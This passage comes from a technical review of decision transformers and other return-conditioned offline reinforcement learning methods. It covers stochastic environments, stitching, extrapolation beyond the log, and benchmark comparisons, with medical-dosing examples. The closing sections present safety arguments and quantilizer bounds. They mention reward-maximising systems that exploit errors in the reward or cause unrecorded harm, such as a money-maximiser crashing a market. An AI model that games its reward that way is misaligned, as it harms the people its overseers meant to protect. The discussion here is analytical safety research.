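The method depends on a good model of how the environment responds to actions, because the second network cannot expose lucky clusters if it predicts badly. Paster and colleagues also warn that this kind of adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and that the clusters can vary between runs. In a hospital, building a good model is harder than managing the training, since predicting a patient's next state from incomplete records is still an unsolved problem.

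### Separating control from chance

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) points out a further weakness of ESPER. Two very different courses of action can have the same average return, and a model conditioned on that average will mix them. If surgery and drug treatment were equally good on average, the model might start with one and then switch to the other.

They also give a counterexample to Paster and colleagues' theorem for policies that use only the current state. In a deterministic task with two successive choices between 0 and 1, suppose one cluster contains the episodes 00 and 11 and the other contains 01 and 10. A policy without memory, conditioned on the first cluster, picks each action half the time and often produces an episode from the second. The theorem as printed avoids this problem because it allows the policy to use the whole history, but the formula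 for training ESPER's policy uses only the current state.

Their own method conditions on z, a learned summary of what happens later in the episode. The summary may describe future actions but must reveal nothing about chance events. In symbols, for every step t,

I(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and I(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Once the history and the present action are known, z must not improve the prediction of the next reward or the next state. To run the model, the program draws many candidate summaries, estimates the average return of each with another network, and conditions on the best.

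If the constraints hold exactly, the estimated return of a summary equals the average return the policy achieves. The proof assumes perfect training and that rewards and next states follow the same probabilities in use as in the log. The second assumption fails if doctors acted on things they saw but did not record. Choosing the highest of many estimates also brings back some of the upward bias that affects value-based methods and that decision transformers were meant to avoid.

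Dichotomy of Control performed as the theory predicts in experiments. Yang and colleagues tested it on the success-or-failure example with 1,000 samples, varying how rare and how good the better action was. The return-conditioned model never favoured either action, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result throughout. They also tested FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. With fairly good data, all the methods performed alike. When 70% of the logged actions were random, the decision transformer had little advantage over behaviour cloning, but Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. The problem can therefore go unnoticed when the logs are good, because copying competent people works well whether or not the target return is sensible.

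### Planning for bad luck on the road

ESPER and Dichotomy of Control are both designed to achieve a high average return, but a policy with a high average may still occasionally kill a patient. Villaflor and colleagues instead plan for the worst case, and they test their method on driving.

In the simplest experiment, one car follows another along a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it speeds away. The follower cannot tell beforehand which will happen. The reward is the distance travelled, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. The logged data came from controllers that ranged from cautious to aggressive, some of which crashed.

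In a driving experiment by Villaflor and colleagues, a decision transformer asked for the highest return in the log crashed every time the leading car braked, and so crashed in half the trials. Its average return was 28.5, worse than the 58.0 of plain behaviour cloning. When asked instead for the average return of the best logged controller, the same model never crashed and earned 68.9, although it drove too cautiously when the road was clear. A target tuned by hand raised this to 73.4. Villaflor and colleagues describe the tuned value as quite arbitrary and expect it to be hard to find in complex environments.

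An alternative, SPLT, trains two separate models, one for the driver's behaviour and one for the world's response. At each step it combines up to 16 styles of driving with up to 16 responses and predicts the return of every combination. It then chooses the style whose lowest predicted return is highest, carries out the first action and plans again. In the braking test it never crashed and scored 78.5, almost the same as the best controller in the log.

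The advantage was smaller in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. In an unfamiliar town, SPLT completed 96.3% of its routes, compared with 92.0% for a decision transformer asked for the highest return, 96.0% for one with a tuned target and 99.0% for implicit Q-learning. On a harder set of routes, the tuned decision transformer had the best overall score, 70.4 against 68.5 for SPLT, but the difference was well within the variation between training runs. Tuning the target by driving in the simulator seems to work about as well as planning for the worst case, but without a simulator, tuning would mean making mistakes in real driving.

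SPLT's caution also depends on its world model. SPLT cannot account for a danger that appears in none of the 16 responses, and a rare danger may well be missing from them. Yang and colleagues also object that the learned summaries still contain chance events. The network infers a driving style from a whole stretch of road, including what the other cars did later, so a style can partly encode their cooperation.

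### Using returns only where they are informative

*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) introduces UNREST, a method that does not model the world. It trains two networks to predict the return and gives only one of them the latest state. A large difference between their predictions means that the last change in the environment had a large effect on the return, so UNREST marks that step as uncertain.

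Between uncertain stretches, the model conditions on the reward up to the next uncertain step and the number of steps until then. In uncertain stretches, it imitates the logged driver without conditioning on returns. A separate predictor selects the mode during driving, and Li and colleagues found that removing this predictor substantially lowered the driving score.

They collected 30 hours of driving from CARLA's built-in autopilot and compared the remedies in an unfamiliar town and new weather. The scores below are percentages averaged over three training runs, and higher is better. The infraction score measures how well the car avoided violations, and the driving score combines safety with progress and comfort.

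| Method | Driving score | Infraction score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 47.6 | 47.3 | 81.8 |
| ESPER | 51.2 | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 52.2 | 62.6 | 68.8 |
| Dichotomy of Control | 54.4 | 51.5 | 84.0 |
| SPLT | 56.4 | 70.7 | 48.2 |
| UNREST | 62.9 | 62.9 | 90.0 |
| Autopilot | 75.3 | 77.5 | 95.8 |

ESPER, which came close to perfect play in Connect Four, committed infractions in the driving tests about as often as the plain decision transformer. Li and colleagues suspect that its training, like that of Dichotomy of Control, works poorly on long and complex drives. SPLT had the best infraction score of the learned methods, partly because its car often stood still. Standing still is fairly safe for a car, but there is no equivalent option when a patient's blood pressure is falling, because withholding treatment is also dangerous.

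UNREST has the best driving score of the learned methods, but it is Li and colleagues' own method and all the evidence comes from simulation. Although it solves part of the problem of luck, it still drove worse and less safely than the autopilot whose actions it had learned from.

The method also relies on two properties that Li and colleagues observed in driving: uncertainty about the return grows with the number of steps considered, and a drive divides into fairly independent tasks, so little is lost by ignoring rewards far ahead. Uncertainty probably grows this way in medicine too, but treatment often doesn't divide into independent tasks, because a drug given today may damage the kidneys next week. If the only reward is for survival to discharge, a return that counts rewards only up to the next uncertain hour usually contains no reward, and the model can do little more than imitate the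 staff.

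## Can it do better than the behaviour in the log, and how does it compare with other methods?

If an action taken in a given state always has the same result, a return-conditioned model can reproduce the best episode in its log. To do better, it has to stitch together good parts of different episodes.

### Stitching on a small map

Imagine a log of two journeys on a map where only arriving at G earns a reward, of 1:

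- Episode 1: A → C → D, return 0
- Episode 2: B → C → G, return 1

A traveller starting at A should go to C and then to G. Neither episode follows this route, but the log contains both steps.

A value-based method finds the route easily. Episode 2 gives the step from C to G a value of 1, and episode 1 gives the step from C to D a value of 0. The best next action at C is worth 1, so the undiscounted training target for the step from A to C is 0 + 1 = 1. The method can use that action even though it comes from another episode.

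A return-conditioned model learns from labels that describe how each episode actually continued. At A, the only label is 0. If the user asks for 0, the model goes to C and then to D. If the user asks for 1, the model will probably still go to C, because the log contains no other action at A. From C, a model given only the current place and a target of 1 goes to G. A decision transformer is also given the earlier part of the episode, so it may go to D instead, as every logged episode that began at A did.

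If we add a third episode that leads from A to a dead end, both actions at A have a label of 0, so the labels give no basis for choosing C over the dead end. In a very similar example, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, the ideal model takes the best route at most half the time, whatever targets the user supplies. With the usual target, which falls only by the rewards received, it never takes that route.

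They also tested real networks, which might generalise to requests that the log does not contain. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. On a log like the first two episodes, a network without memory did almost as well as value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely. When the log also included journeys that led away from the goal, the network without memory failed too. One of the two value-based methods also did poorly on this log, so a method that can stitch in theory may not succeed in practice.

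Stitching assumes that the traveller's route to C does not matter. This is true on a map, but two patients with the same blood pressure may have reached it through different illnesses and may respond differently to the next dose. Nobody in the log has received a stitched treatment from start to finish, so the log does not contain its outcome. A model that follows only complete treatment sequences from the log at least avoids this risk.

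### When whole good episodes are rare

A second problem arises when the log is finite. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate it with a deterministic environment where the first action leads to either a good branch or a poor one. The behaviour policy takes each branch half the time. In the good branch, the right action gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the behaviour policy chooses it only 10% of the time. In the poor branch, the right action gives a reward of 0.5, and the behaviour policy chooses it half the time. A wrong action in either branch ends the rewards.

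Suppose the user asks for a return of 3. The good branch must give its reward three times in a row, a 1 in 1,000 chance. The poor branch must give its reward six times in a row, a 1 in 64 chance. Most logged returns of 3 therefore came from the poor branch, so the model is more likely to choose it. The same happens with any whole-number target below half the number of steps, H.

Only a return above H/2 identifies the good branch, because the poor branch cannot yield that much. The chance of such an episode is at most 10^(−H/2). For 20 steps that is one in ten billion, so the log would need about ten billion episodes to contain one useful example. A value-based method needs only examples of each individual step. The right action in the good branch appears in about one episode in twenty, so a few hundred episodes would be enough.

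The example depends on a very poor behaviour policy. If that policy had chosen the right action in the good branch 90% of the time, 35% of the episodes that entered the branch would have had ten correct choices in a row. Competent staff may well produce enough good episodes for return conditioning to work, but their competence also leaves less room for improvement.

Networks can sometimes fill the gaps by learning from episodes with other returns, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether the problem also arises in practice. They recorded 100 random walks on a plane with a goal region that gave a reward of 1 per step. When a ring around the goal gave a reward of −1 per step, almost no walks had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the models did well with the same kind of walks, but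 implicit Q-learning still did better.

### Why the shortest-path demonstration worked

Chen and colleagues opened their 2021 paper with an example that seems to contradict this. They generated 1,000 random walks of ten steps on a network of 20 nodes, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. A transformer trained on these walks found routes almost as short as the shortest possible, and 15.8% of its routes were new combinations of segments from different walks.

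In this demonstration, the target was chosen afresh at every node. The model predicted how likely each return was from there, and the program multiplied these probabilities by a preference for short routes raised to the tenth power, which gave a two-step route 58 times the weight of a five-step route. At C in the small map, this procedure would raise the target from 0 to 1, because a return of 1 is possible from there. The standard decision transformer never does this, and Chen and colleagues did not use the procedure in their other experiments.

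The data also helped. A random walker's next step does not depend on where the walk began, so the history did not help the model predict it. The walks contained 10,000 steps, or about 500 per node, and the routes were short, so many of the best ones appeared whole in the log. The moves were also deterministic, so repeating the moves of a short recorded route would always reproduce that route.

### Four repairs and their costs

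Several groups have tried to give return-conditioned models the ability to stitch, in one case by correcting the labels. The Q-learning decision transformer, which Yamagata and colleagues proposed in 2023, first trains a value-based method on the log and then replaces recorded returns with that method's estimates. On the small map, the label for going from A to C would rise from 0 to about 1. The transformer's training remains supervised, but it now depends on the value-based method, and any overestimates end up in the labels.

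*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) leaves the labels unchanged and varies how much history the model uses. An additional output estimates the highest return that usually follows a given stretch of history. Its training loss penalises underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates, which pushes the estimate towards the maximum. At each step the program tries several history lengths and uses the one with the highest estimate. For a traveller who reaches C from A, the estimate is 0 with the full history and 1 with the present place alone, so the program drops A from the history and goes to G.

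This adds little to the training and removes the need for a target return. However, the program discards history when that history predicts a poor result. Forgetting a robot's clumsy start is usually harmless on a benchmark. But if a patient reacted badly to a drug six hours ago, a shorter record may look more promising because it omits the reaction, and the program could recommend the drug again.

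The method of Liu and colleagues trains a second network to estimate the highest return-to-go that the log contains from each state. At every step, the program requests that return. They prove that in a deterministic environment the resulting ideal policy is at least as good as any that uses the standard target. On the map with a dead end, a single look ahead is still not enough, because the best logged return at A is 0 for both actions. Their extended version therefore also relabels the log, working backwards through each episode and replacing a label with

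reward + best labelled return from the next state

whenever this is higher. After at most H − 1 passes, the method recovers the best policy that uses only logged actions. Liu and colleagues point out that each pass uses only returns known to be achievable, whereas a value-based update relies on estimates. Even so, the extended version is close to a value-based method.

The proof covers only deterministic environments. In a stochastic one, the highest return recorded from a state may be due to luck, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can then be arbitrarily poor. The second network also needs a setting that depends on how rare good episodes are. In their maze test, the target had to be about the 95th percentile of returns when 10% of the episodes reached the goal, and the 99th when 1% did.

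The fourth repair adds a value estimate to the training itself. QT, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a transformer to imitate the logged actions while also preferring actions that a separately learned Q function rates highly. In outline, its loss is

imitation error − λ × Q(s, â),

where â is the model's action and λ sets the influence of the value estimate. QT also uses Q to choose the target return. This gives up most of the original simplicity, because QT optimises against a learned function, which the original decision transformer avoided.

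The scores suggest that the simplicity reduced performance. Liu and colleagues compared these methods on D4RL, a public collection of logs used to benchmark most offline methods. On a scale where 100 is an expert's score, the plain decision transformer averaged 74.7 across nine logs of simulated walking and running robots, the version with their single-step repair averaged 76.5, and QT averaged 89.8. The difference is much larger in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. On one log from the medium-sized maze, the decision transformer scored 0, the repaired version 2 to 3, and QT 59.

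Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern on six of the nine robot logs. The plain decision transformer averaged 52.5, the elastic version 63.4 and implicit Q-learning 66.7. The Q-learning decision transformer, whose scores they took from its original paper, averaged 45.5, so adding value estimates does not always help. When one model had to control four different robots, the elastic version did best, averaging 69 against 59 for implicit Q-learning and 48 for the plain decision transformer.

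### The comparisons of 2021

The decision transformer's reputation is based on results Chen and colleagues reported in 2021. For Atari, they trained it on 500,000 steps, 1% of those recorded while another program learned to play. They averaged scores over three training runs and scaled them so that a professional player's score was 100.

| Game | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Behaviour cloning | Cloning the best 10% |
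|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The decision transformer lost badly on Qbert, where it did no better than behaviour cloning. Its lead on Breakout is uncertain because its score had a standard deviation of 97.5.

In Chen and colleagues' 2021 comparison on the nine D4RL robot logs, the decision transformer averaged 74.7, conservative Q-learning (CQL) 63.9 and behaviour cloning 46.4. The CQL scores came from the paper that introduced CQL. In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues ran both methods on the same tasks, and CQL averaged 83.6 and the decision transformer 77.5. CQL's average on the three logs with the most varied data rose from 40.5 to 78.4. The decision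 transformer's widely quoted lead in 2021 therefore depended heavily on which CQL results it was compared with.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their model did more than copy the best episodes. On eight robot logs, cloning only the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for the decision transformer. Cloning the best episodes did very badly on Atari, where the log was much smaller. Brandfonbrener and colleagues offer an explanation. The two methods have similar theoretical guarantees, but return conditioning also learns from the episodes that cloning discards, which matters most when data is scarce. Choosing what percentage to clone also requires test runs in the environment.

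In the key-and-door task, the pattern was the same with 1,000 random episodes as with 10,000. With 1,000, the decision transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, CQL 13.1% and cloning of the successful episodes 69.9%.

### Which conditions favour which method

Later studies varied the conditions more systematically, starting with how often rewards appear in the log. Bhargava and colleagues moved the whole return of each D4RL episode to its last step and retrained every method, with five runs each. They also used logs from two simulated robot-arm tasks, which came with both frequent and sparse rewards.

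In November 2025, Caunhye and Jeewa ran a smaller test, reported in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They used four logs of a simulated four-legged robot walking in the open, with four training runs each. In their sparse-reward version, the best quarter of the episodes earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0. The figures below are averages over the logs in each test. They are success rates for the robot arm and D4RL scores elsewhere.

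| Test | Rewards | Decision transformer | CQL | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues, nine robot logs | frequent | 77.5 | 83.6 | not tested |
| | sparse | 76.6 | 40.8 | not tested |
| Bhargava and colleagues, robot arm | frequent | 89.6 | 35.2 | not tested |
| | sparse | 88.2 | 30.0 | not tested |
| Caunhye and Jeewa, four-legged robot | frequent | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 |
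| | sparse | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |

The timing of the reward hardly affects decision transformers, because the return-to-go at the first step is the same whether the reward arrives during the episode or at the end. A value-based method has to pass the final reward back one step at a time, and errors can build up on the way. Part of CQL's collapse on the nine robot logs may be an artefact of delaying the reward. The delayed reward depends on the whole episode, while CQL assumes that the current state contains everything relevant, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may break this assumption.

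Sparse rewards alone do not make a decision transformer the better choice. AntMaze also has sparse rewards, and the plain decision transformer scored 0 on its medium-sized maze. In the tests above, the logs contained complete episodes with good returns that the model could copy, whereas in the larger mazes a method has to assemble the route from fragments.

Data quality has a more complicated effect. When Bhargava and colleagues trained only on the episodes with the highest returns, CQL reached its best score with about 5% of the log, while the decision transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse episodes sometimes harmed CQL but never the decision transformer, probably because the return labels let it distinguish good behaviour from bad. On the worst episodes of the most varied logs, the decision transformer learned 33% faster.

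Very small logs of skilled behaviour can also favour return conditioning. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand twirling a pen, the decision transformer beat both value-based methods. The value-based methods recovered with 5,000 demonstrations from an expert policy. On most of their other logs, especially in AntMaze, value-based methods did better.

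Bhargava and colleagues found that decision transformers and behaviour cloning held up better than CQL on long tasks. This seems to conflict with the ten-billion-episode example, which suggests that return conditioning should suffer most as episodes grow longer. But that theoretical problem arises when complete good episodes become rare. If human operators usually finish the task, the log still contains plenty of them, while a value-based method such as CQL has more steps over which to accumulate errors.

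Randomness favours value-based methods, for the reasons shown in the gambling examples. In the experiments by Bhargava and colleagues, CQL did best when the environment was highly random and the data was poor. In hospital records, the outcome often arrives late and skilled staff made most of the decisions, which suits return conditioning, but patients respond unpredictably, which favours value-based methods.

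Caunhye and Jeewa also found that the standard deviation of results between training runs was 1 to 10 points for the decision transformer and reached 21 for both value-based methods. A method with consistent results can still be unsafe, because it may make the same mistake in every run. The decision transformer took 7.5 hours to train, compared with 5 for CQL and 2 for implicit Q-learning, but the extra time is unlikely to matter in a hospital.

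### Results from 2026

Recent work has moved away from conditioning only on the return. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that a return describes the future too vaguely, because very different courses of action can earn the same total. Its model instead predicts a compact summary of the next stretch of the episode and conditions its action on that. It learns to do this from logs without rewards. The predicted future is not necessarily a good one, so at this stage the model mostly imitates the logged behaviour. It then trains in the environment, where a learned value function steers it towards reward.

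In their comparison, DT-JEPA had the best score on 10 of 12 logs of walking and running robots. On the nine logs used in earlier comparisons, it averaged 87.8 and QT averaged 86.7. But Liu and colleagues reported an average of 89.8 for QT on the same nine tasks, so QT's two reported averages differ by more than DT-JEPA's lead over QT. The maze results are also mixed. On one log from the medium-sized maze, DT-JEPA scored 73.9 and QT scored 56.2, but on another log, a variant called the long-short decision transformer scored 79.9 and DT-JEPA scored 52.9.

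Ni and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered when a robot had to pursue a new reward. Conditioning on return gave an average of 66.6, and replacing the return with a single predicted future raised it to 75.8. The complete method reached 87.3, or 80.4 without the value function. Because the method relies on practice runs, it is unsuitable where the model cannot be allowed to make mistakes.

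### Advantage labels in large robot models

Conditioning on a measure of quality has also spread to large robot models, which take camera images and written instructions and produce movements. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a training method called RECAP, which gives such a model a short text label marking each action's advantage as positive or negative. In use, the model always receives the positive label.

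The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the return to expect from the state on average. A return label reports how the episode went, so it also reflects how easy the situation was. An advantage label compares the action with what usually happens from the same state. A good action in a hopeless situation has a low return but can still have a positive advantage.

In the 320 dosing cases, 12.5% of patients reached the requested return: 10% when nurses raised the dose and 50% when they held it. Raising therefore has an advantage of −2.5 percentage points and holding one of +37.5. A model asked for a positive advantage would always hold the dose, while the return-conditioned model held it only 25% of the time. The advantage label removes the effect of how often nurses chose each action, but not the effect of which patients they chose it for.

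Advantage labels require a value function, one of the components decision transformers were designed to avoid. Physical Intelligence trains its value function to predict how many steps remain until the robot completes its task. The company computes the advantage by comparing predictions before and after a stretch of recorded behaviour, so luck within that stretch can still affect the label. The policy still learns by supervised prediction from both good and bad actions, as a decision transformer does.

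The company tested RECAP on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number of completed tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains came partly from data beyond a fixed log. The robots practised between rounds of training, and people stepped in to correct them. The method labelled every human correction as positive.

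## What happens when it is asked for more than the log contains?

A user who wants better results than any in the log can enter a higher target return, as Chen and colleagues did in some of the first experiments. The model then has to extrapolate, which means producing an output for an input unlike those in its training data.

The unfamiliar input can be the return or the state. In the dosing record, no patient can earn more than 4 in four hours, so a requested return of 20 lies outside any possible log. If every logged patient started above 50 mmHg, a new patient at 35 mmHg also lies outside the log, even when the requested return is modest. The user can at least compare the requested return with the highest logged return. States are harder to check, because 20 measurements may each be within their logged range and still form a combination that no logged patient had.

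A reasonable requested return can also become unattainable after a bad hour, as in the dosing example, where it rose to 5 when at most 3 could still be earned. The model may then be given a return and a state that are both unlike those in the log, while the treatment is going badly.

### Why there is always an answer

If a return never followed a given state in the log, the formula for the ideal model is undefined, because the fraction P(R | s, a) / P(R | s) becomes 0/0. The network's output then depends on its architecture and on how it generalises from other cases.

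The model still computes an action when the requested return is higher than any in the log. Its first layer multiplies the requested return by learned weights, and this calculation can be done for 20 as well as for 2. Its last step converts the scores of the available doses into probabilities that add up to 1, whatever the scores are. The model can therefore output an ordinary-looking dose even when the requested return is absurd.

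The user cannot tell from the network's probabilities whether the log contains similar cases. If it does, a probability of 0.95 for raising the dose means that staff raised it in about 95% of the similar cases with the requested return. If it does not, the network can still output 0.95. A separate program could compare each state and requested return with the log, but a decision transformer does not include one.

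### The evidence of 2021

Chen and colleagues asked their models for a range of returns and compared these with the returns achieved. The two were strongly correlated on every task and almost identical on some. On Seaquest, a submarine game, the model exceeded the best logged episode when asked to, which they took as a sign that decision transformers can sometimes extrapolate.

"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" tried Atari target returns of one, three and five times the highest return in the log, according to its supplement. The final targets were about equal to that maximum for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the maximum for Qbert (2,500) and Seaquest (1,450).

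These figures imply that the best logged returns were about 500 on Qbert and 290 on Seaquest. But behaviour cloning, which receives no target, averaged 2,464 and 969 points on the same games. A clone is unlikely to average three to five times the score of the best episode it learned from. More likely, the logged returns and test scores were calculated differently, since Atari researchers often cap each reward at 1 during training. If so, the factor of five does not measure how far the request exceeded the log, and the Seaquest result is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems.

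On Qbert, Chen and colleagues also used a target return of 14,000 in one set of tests and reported no significant effect on performance. This may be because their Atari network passes each embedded return through a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same values for all targets beyond a certain size.

Five times the logged maximum could be a real goal in a game with no practical limit on the score, but in the dosing record it is 20, which no sequence of doses could achieve. Such a target is a tuning setting, and the only way to learn its effect is to try it. *Decision Transformer*'s robot experiments used an expert's typical return, or half of it for one running robot whose logs contained no expert data, instead of searching for targets by trial and error. A hospital cannot try out targets on patients, and it may not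 know what return an ideal doctor would earn.

The same practice has been suggested for language models. The forum post *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* introduces software for training language models on reward labels. It lists as a possible benefit that users could request a reward of 2 after training a model on rewards of at most 1, but leaves open whether the results would be better.

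### Asking for an expert's return

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the decision transformer with the simple network of Emmons and colleagues without tuning the target return. It set the target to an expert's return for every model, including models trained on logs with no expert episodes.

On a poor log of a walking robot, the simple network's results tracked the requested return up to about the best return in the log, then dropped sharply. On two better logs of the same robot, high requests did not cause such a drop. The decision transformer's results did not drop sharply on any of the three logs.

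Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer held up because its attention layers can give little weight to the requested return, which is a separate token. The simple network cannot do this because it receives the state and the return as a single input. To test this explanation, they merged the return and state tokens in a decision transformer. The modified model followed the requested return closely within the log's range, but its performance deteriorated quickly beyond it.

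Their remedy, conservative regularisation, takes logged episodes with returns in the top 5% and raises their return labels to at least the highest in the log. It then penalises the network if its action under the raised label differs from the logged action. In effect, this trains the network to imitate the best logged episodes when it is asked for a return higher than any in the log. A second change makes high-return episodes appear more often in training. They applied both changes to the simple network but only the second to the decision transformer.

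The scores below are D4RL scores averaged over ten training runs.

| Log | Simple network | With remedy | Decision transformer | With reweighting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, mixed early data | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Running robot, one mediocre policy | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Average of nine logs | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

A score of −0.4 is slightly worse than acting at random. The log contained enough information to score 40, but asking the model for too high a return made that information useless. The remedy prevents this collapse, but mainly by making the model fall back on its best examples. Conservative Q-learning still scored higher, averaging 80.6.

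A simpler safeguard is to cap requests at the highest return in the log. But Nguyen and colleagues found that the best target for the simple network was 0.8 times that maximum on one walking-robot log and the maximum itself on two others, so the cap also needs tuning by trial runs.

### When the request changes nothing

A model that does not respond to excessive return targets may not respond to sensible ones either. This matters for safety because setting a moderate target is one way to stop a model from taking risks, but it works only if the target affects what the model does. In the braking experiment of Villaflor and colleagues, a lower target prevented every crash.

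Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, tested requests for returns within the range of the log. For each log they chose seven evenly spaced targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns, and measured the average gap between the requested and the achieved return. On their scale the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. The decision transformer missed by an average of 19.5 across 12 robot logs. On Atari games it missed by 20.4 on Pong, 21.8 on Breakout, 42.5 on Seaquest and 184.1 on Qbert. An average miss of 184 means that many Qbert results were far outside the range of requested returns.

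On one log of a four-legged robot, the remaining return-to-go fell steadily through the episode and ended far below zero for every target. The robot kept behaving as before even after it had earned the return the user asked for. Tanaka and colleagues found that this model's first attention layer gave most of its weight to the states and very little to the returns.

Two added layers are meant to keep the network from ignoring the requested return. One attends only to returns, and the other uses the return at each step to rescale that step's state and action vectors. These changes reduced the average error to 10.8 on the robots and 40.7 on Qbert, but the error stayed at about 36 on a log from a single half-trained running robot. Episodes from one policy may be too similar for a network to learn how to earn a very different return.

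Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested a wider range of targets on nine robot logs. On the running robot, the decision transformer barely responded to the request. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 29.2 on the log just mentioned. Its usual score on that log was 42.6. If the targets ran evenly from 0 to 100, a model that ignored them and always scored 42.6 would have had almost the same error, 29.8.

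On the running robot's mixed early data, Yang and Zhang surprisingly measured a larger error for the redesigned network of Tanaka and colleagues (50.2) than for the ordinary decision transformer (30.9). Tanaka and colleagues had found that the redesign reduced the error from 7.2 to 1.8 on the same data. The two groups calculate errors differently, but that alone probably does not explain why the ranking reversed. The best episodes in this log fall well short of an expert's return, so many of the returns requested in Yang and Zhang's test were probably higher than any in the log. The redesigned network cannot ignore such requests, and may have failed for the same reason as the merged tokens of Nguyen and colleagues.

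### Using a value function to enforce the order

Yang and Zhang propose a third approach, Q-ALIGN DT, which trains a value function alongside the transformer. During training, the program randomly raises or lowers the requested return and compares the model's actions before and after the change. If the higher request produces the action with the lower estimated value, the program penalises the difference. It checks only the order of the two values, because their exact sizes may be wrong.

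This lowered the average error on the nine logs from 21.4 to 9.0, compared with 18.6 for the redesigned network. The running robot sped up and slowed down as the request changed. QT, the transformer that also learns to favor actions with high estimated values, had an average error of 34.2. It scores well when the user asks for the maximum return, but it chooses actions that lead to high returns even when the user asks for less.

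Yang and Zhang also prove that, in an idealised case, their model chooses the action with the highest estimated value as the request grows without limit. This is more predictable than an ordinary network, which might do anything, but it brings back the maximisation that causes value-based methods to overestimate unfamiliar actions. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the log covers every possible action. No hospital's log does, so an extreme request could lead the model to choose something like the tenfold dose that nobody gave.

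### The case for staying close to the log

Some AI safety researchers see it as an advantage that return-conditioned models stay close to recorded behaviour. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) draws an analogy with image generation. A program that adjusts an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat produces a strange mixture of whiskers and fur, while a model trained to generate normal images produces a normal-looking cat. Similarly, a program that searches for the highest reward may find a bizarre way to get it, while a decision transformer conditioned on a high reward should act like a person who did well.

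Marks gives three reasons to expect such a model to be safer. First, it does not have to explore during training, so it cannot break anything while it learns. Second, people's behaviour reflects values that the reward omits. If nobody in the log ever knocked over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if the reward does not penalise it. Third, the model is less likely to produce new behaviour, including ways to exploit errors in the reward. However, its performance is limited to roughly that of the best people in the log. Marks considers these arguments suggestive and worth testing by experiment, not proof that the models are safe.

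The result depends heavily on how the user sets the target. Marks prefers to condition on a high percentile of past rewards, such as the 95th, because this resembles a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions that people might take, keeps the top fraction and picks one of them at random. It imitates people if it keeps every action, and becomes a maximiser as the fraction shrinks towards zero. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies advanced AI. The abstract of Taylor's paper, printed in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), explains the motive with the example of a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if this causes a crash.

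Applied to a log, the idea gives a simple bound. Let α be the fraction of episodes kept, and let H be some harm that the reward may not record. Then

P(H | top α) = P(H and top α) / α ≤ P(H) / α.

The selected episodes therefore contain the harm at most 1/α times as often as the log does. Suppose a log of a million episodes includes 100 with a certain harm, a rate of 1 in 10,000. The top 1% is 10,000 episodes, so if all 100 harmful episodes are among them, the rate is 1 in 100. The limit is 1 in 500 for the top 5% and 1 in 10 for the top 0.1%. A request for more than the log contains corresponds to α = 0, where the bound gives no guarantee.

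The worst case is when harmful episodes also have high returns, as might happen with the vasopressor's unrecorded kidney damage. If harmful episodes have low returns, selecting for high returns removes them, and the actual harm is far below the bound.

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) restates another of Taylor's results. If the designer knows nothing about the hidden harm and refuses to make any action more than 1/α times as common as it is among people, no other method achieves a higher expected reward than quantilizing. Quantilizers are therefore attractive when people's normal behaviour is known to be safe and a modest improvement is enough.

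*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from models that imitate people, is less optimistic, because any gain in power weakens the guarantee. The replies add that the recorded behaviour may not be safe to begin with, and that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm has no upper limit. Showing that a harm is rare is also hard. If it never appears in a log of 10,000 independent episodes, its true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Sampling only from the top 1% could multiply that rate by up to 100, which raises the bound to 3 in 100.

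### Why acting can exceed the bound

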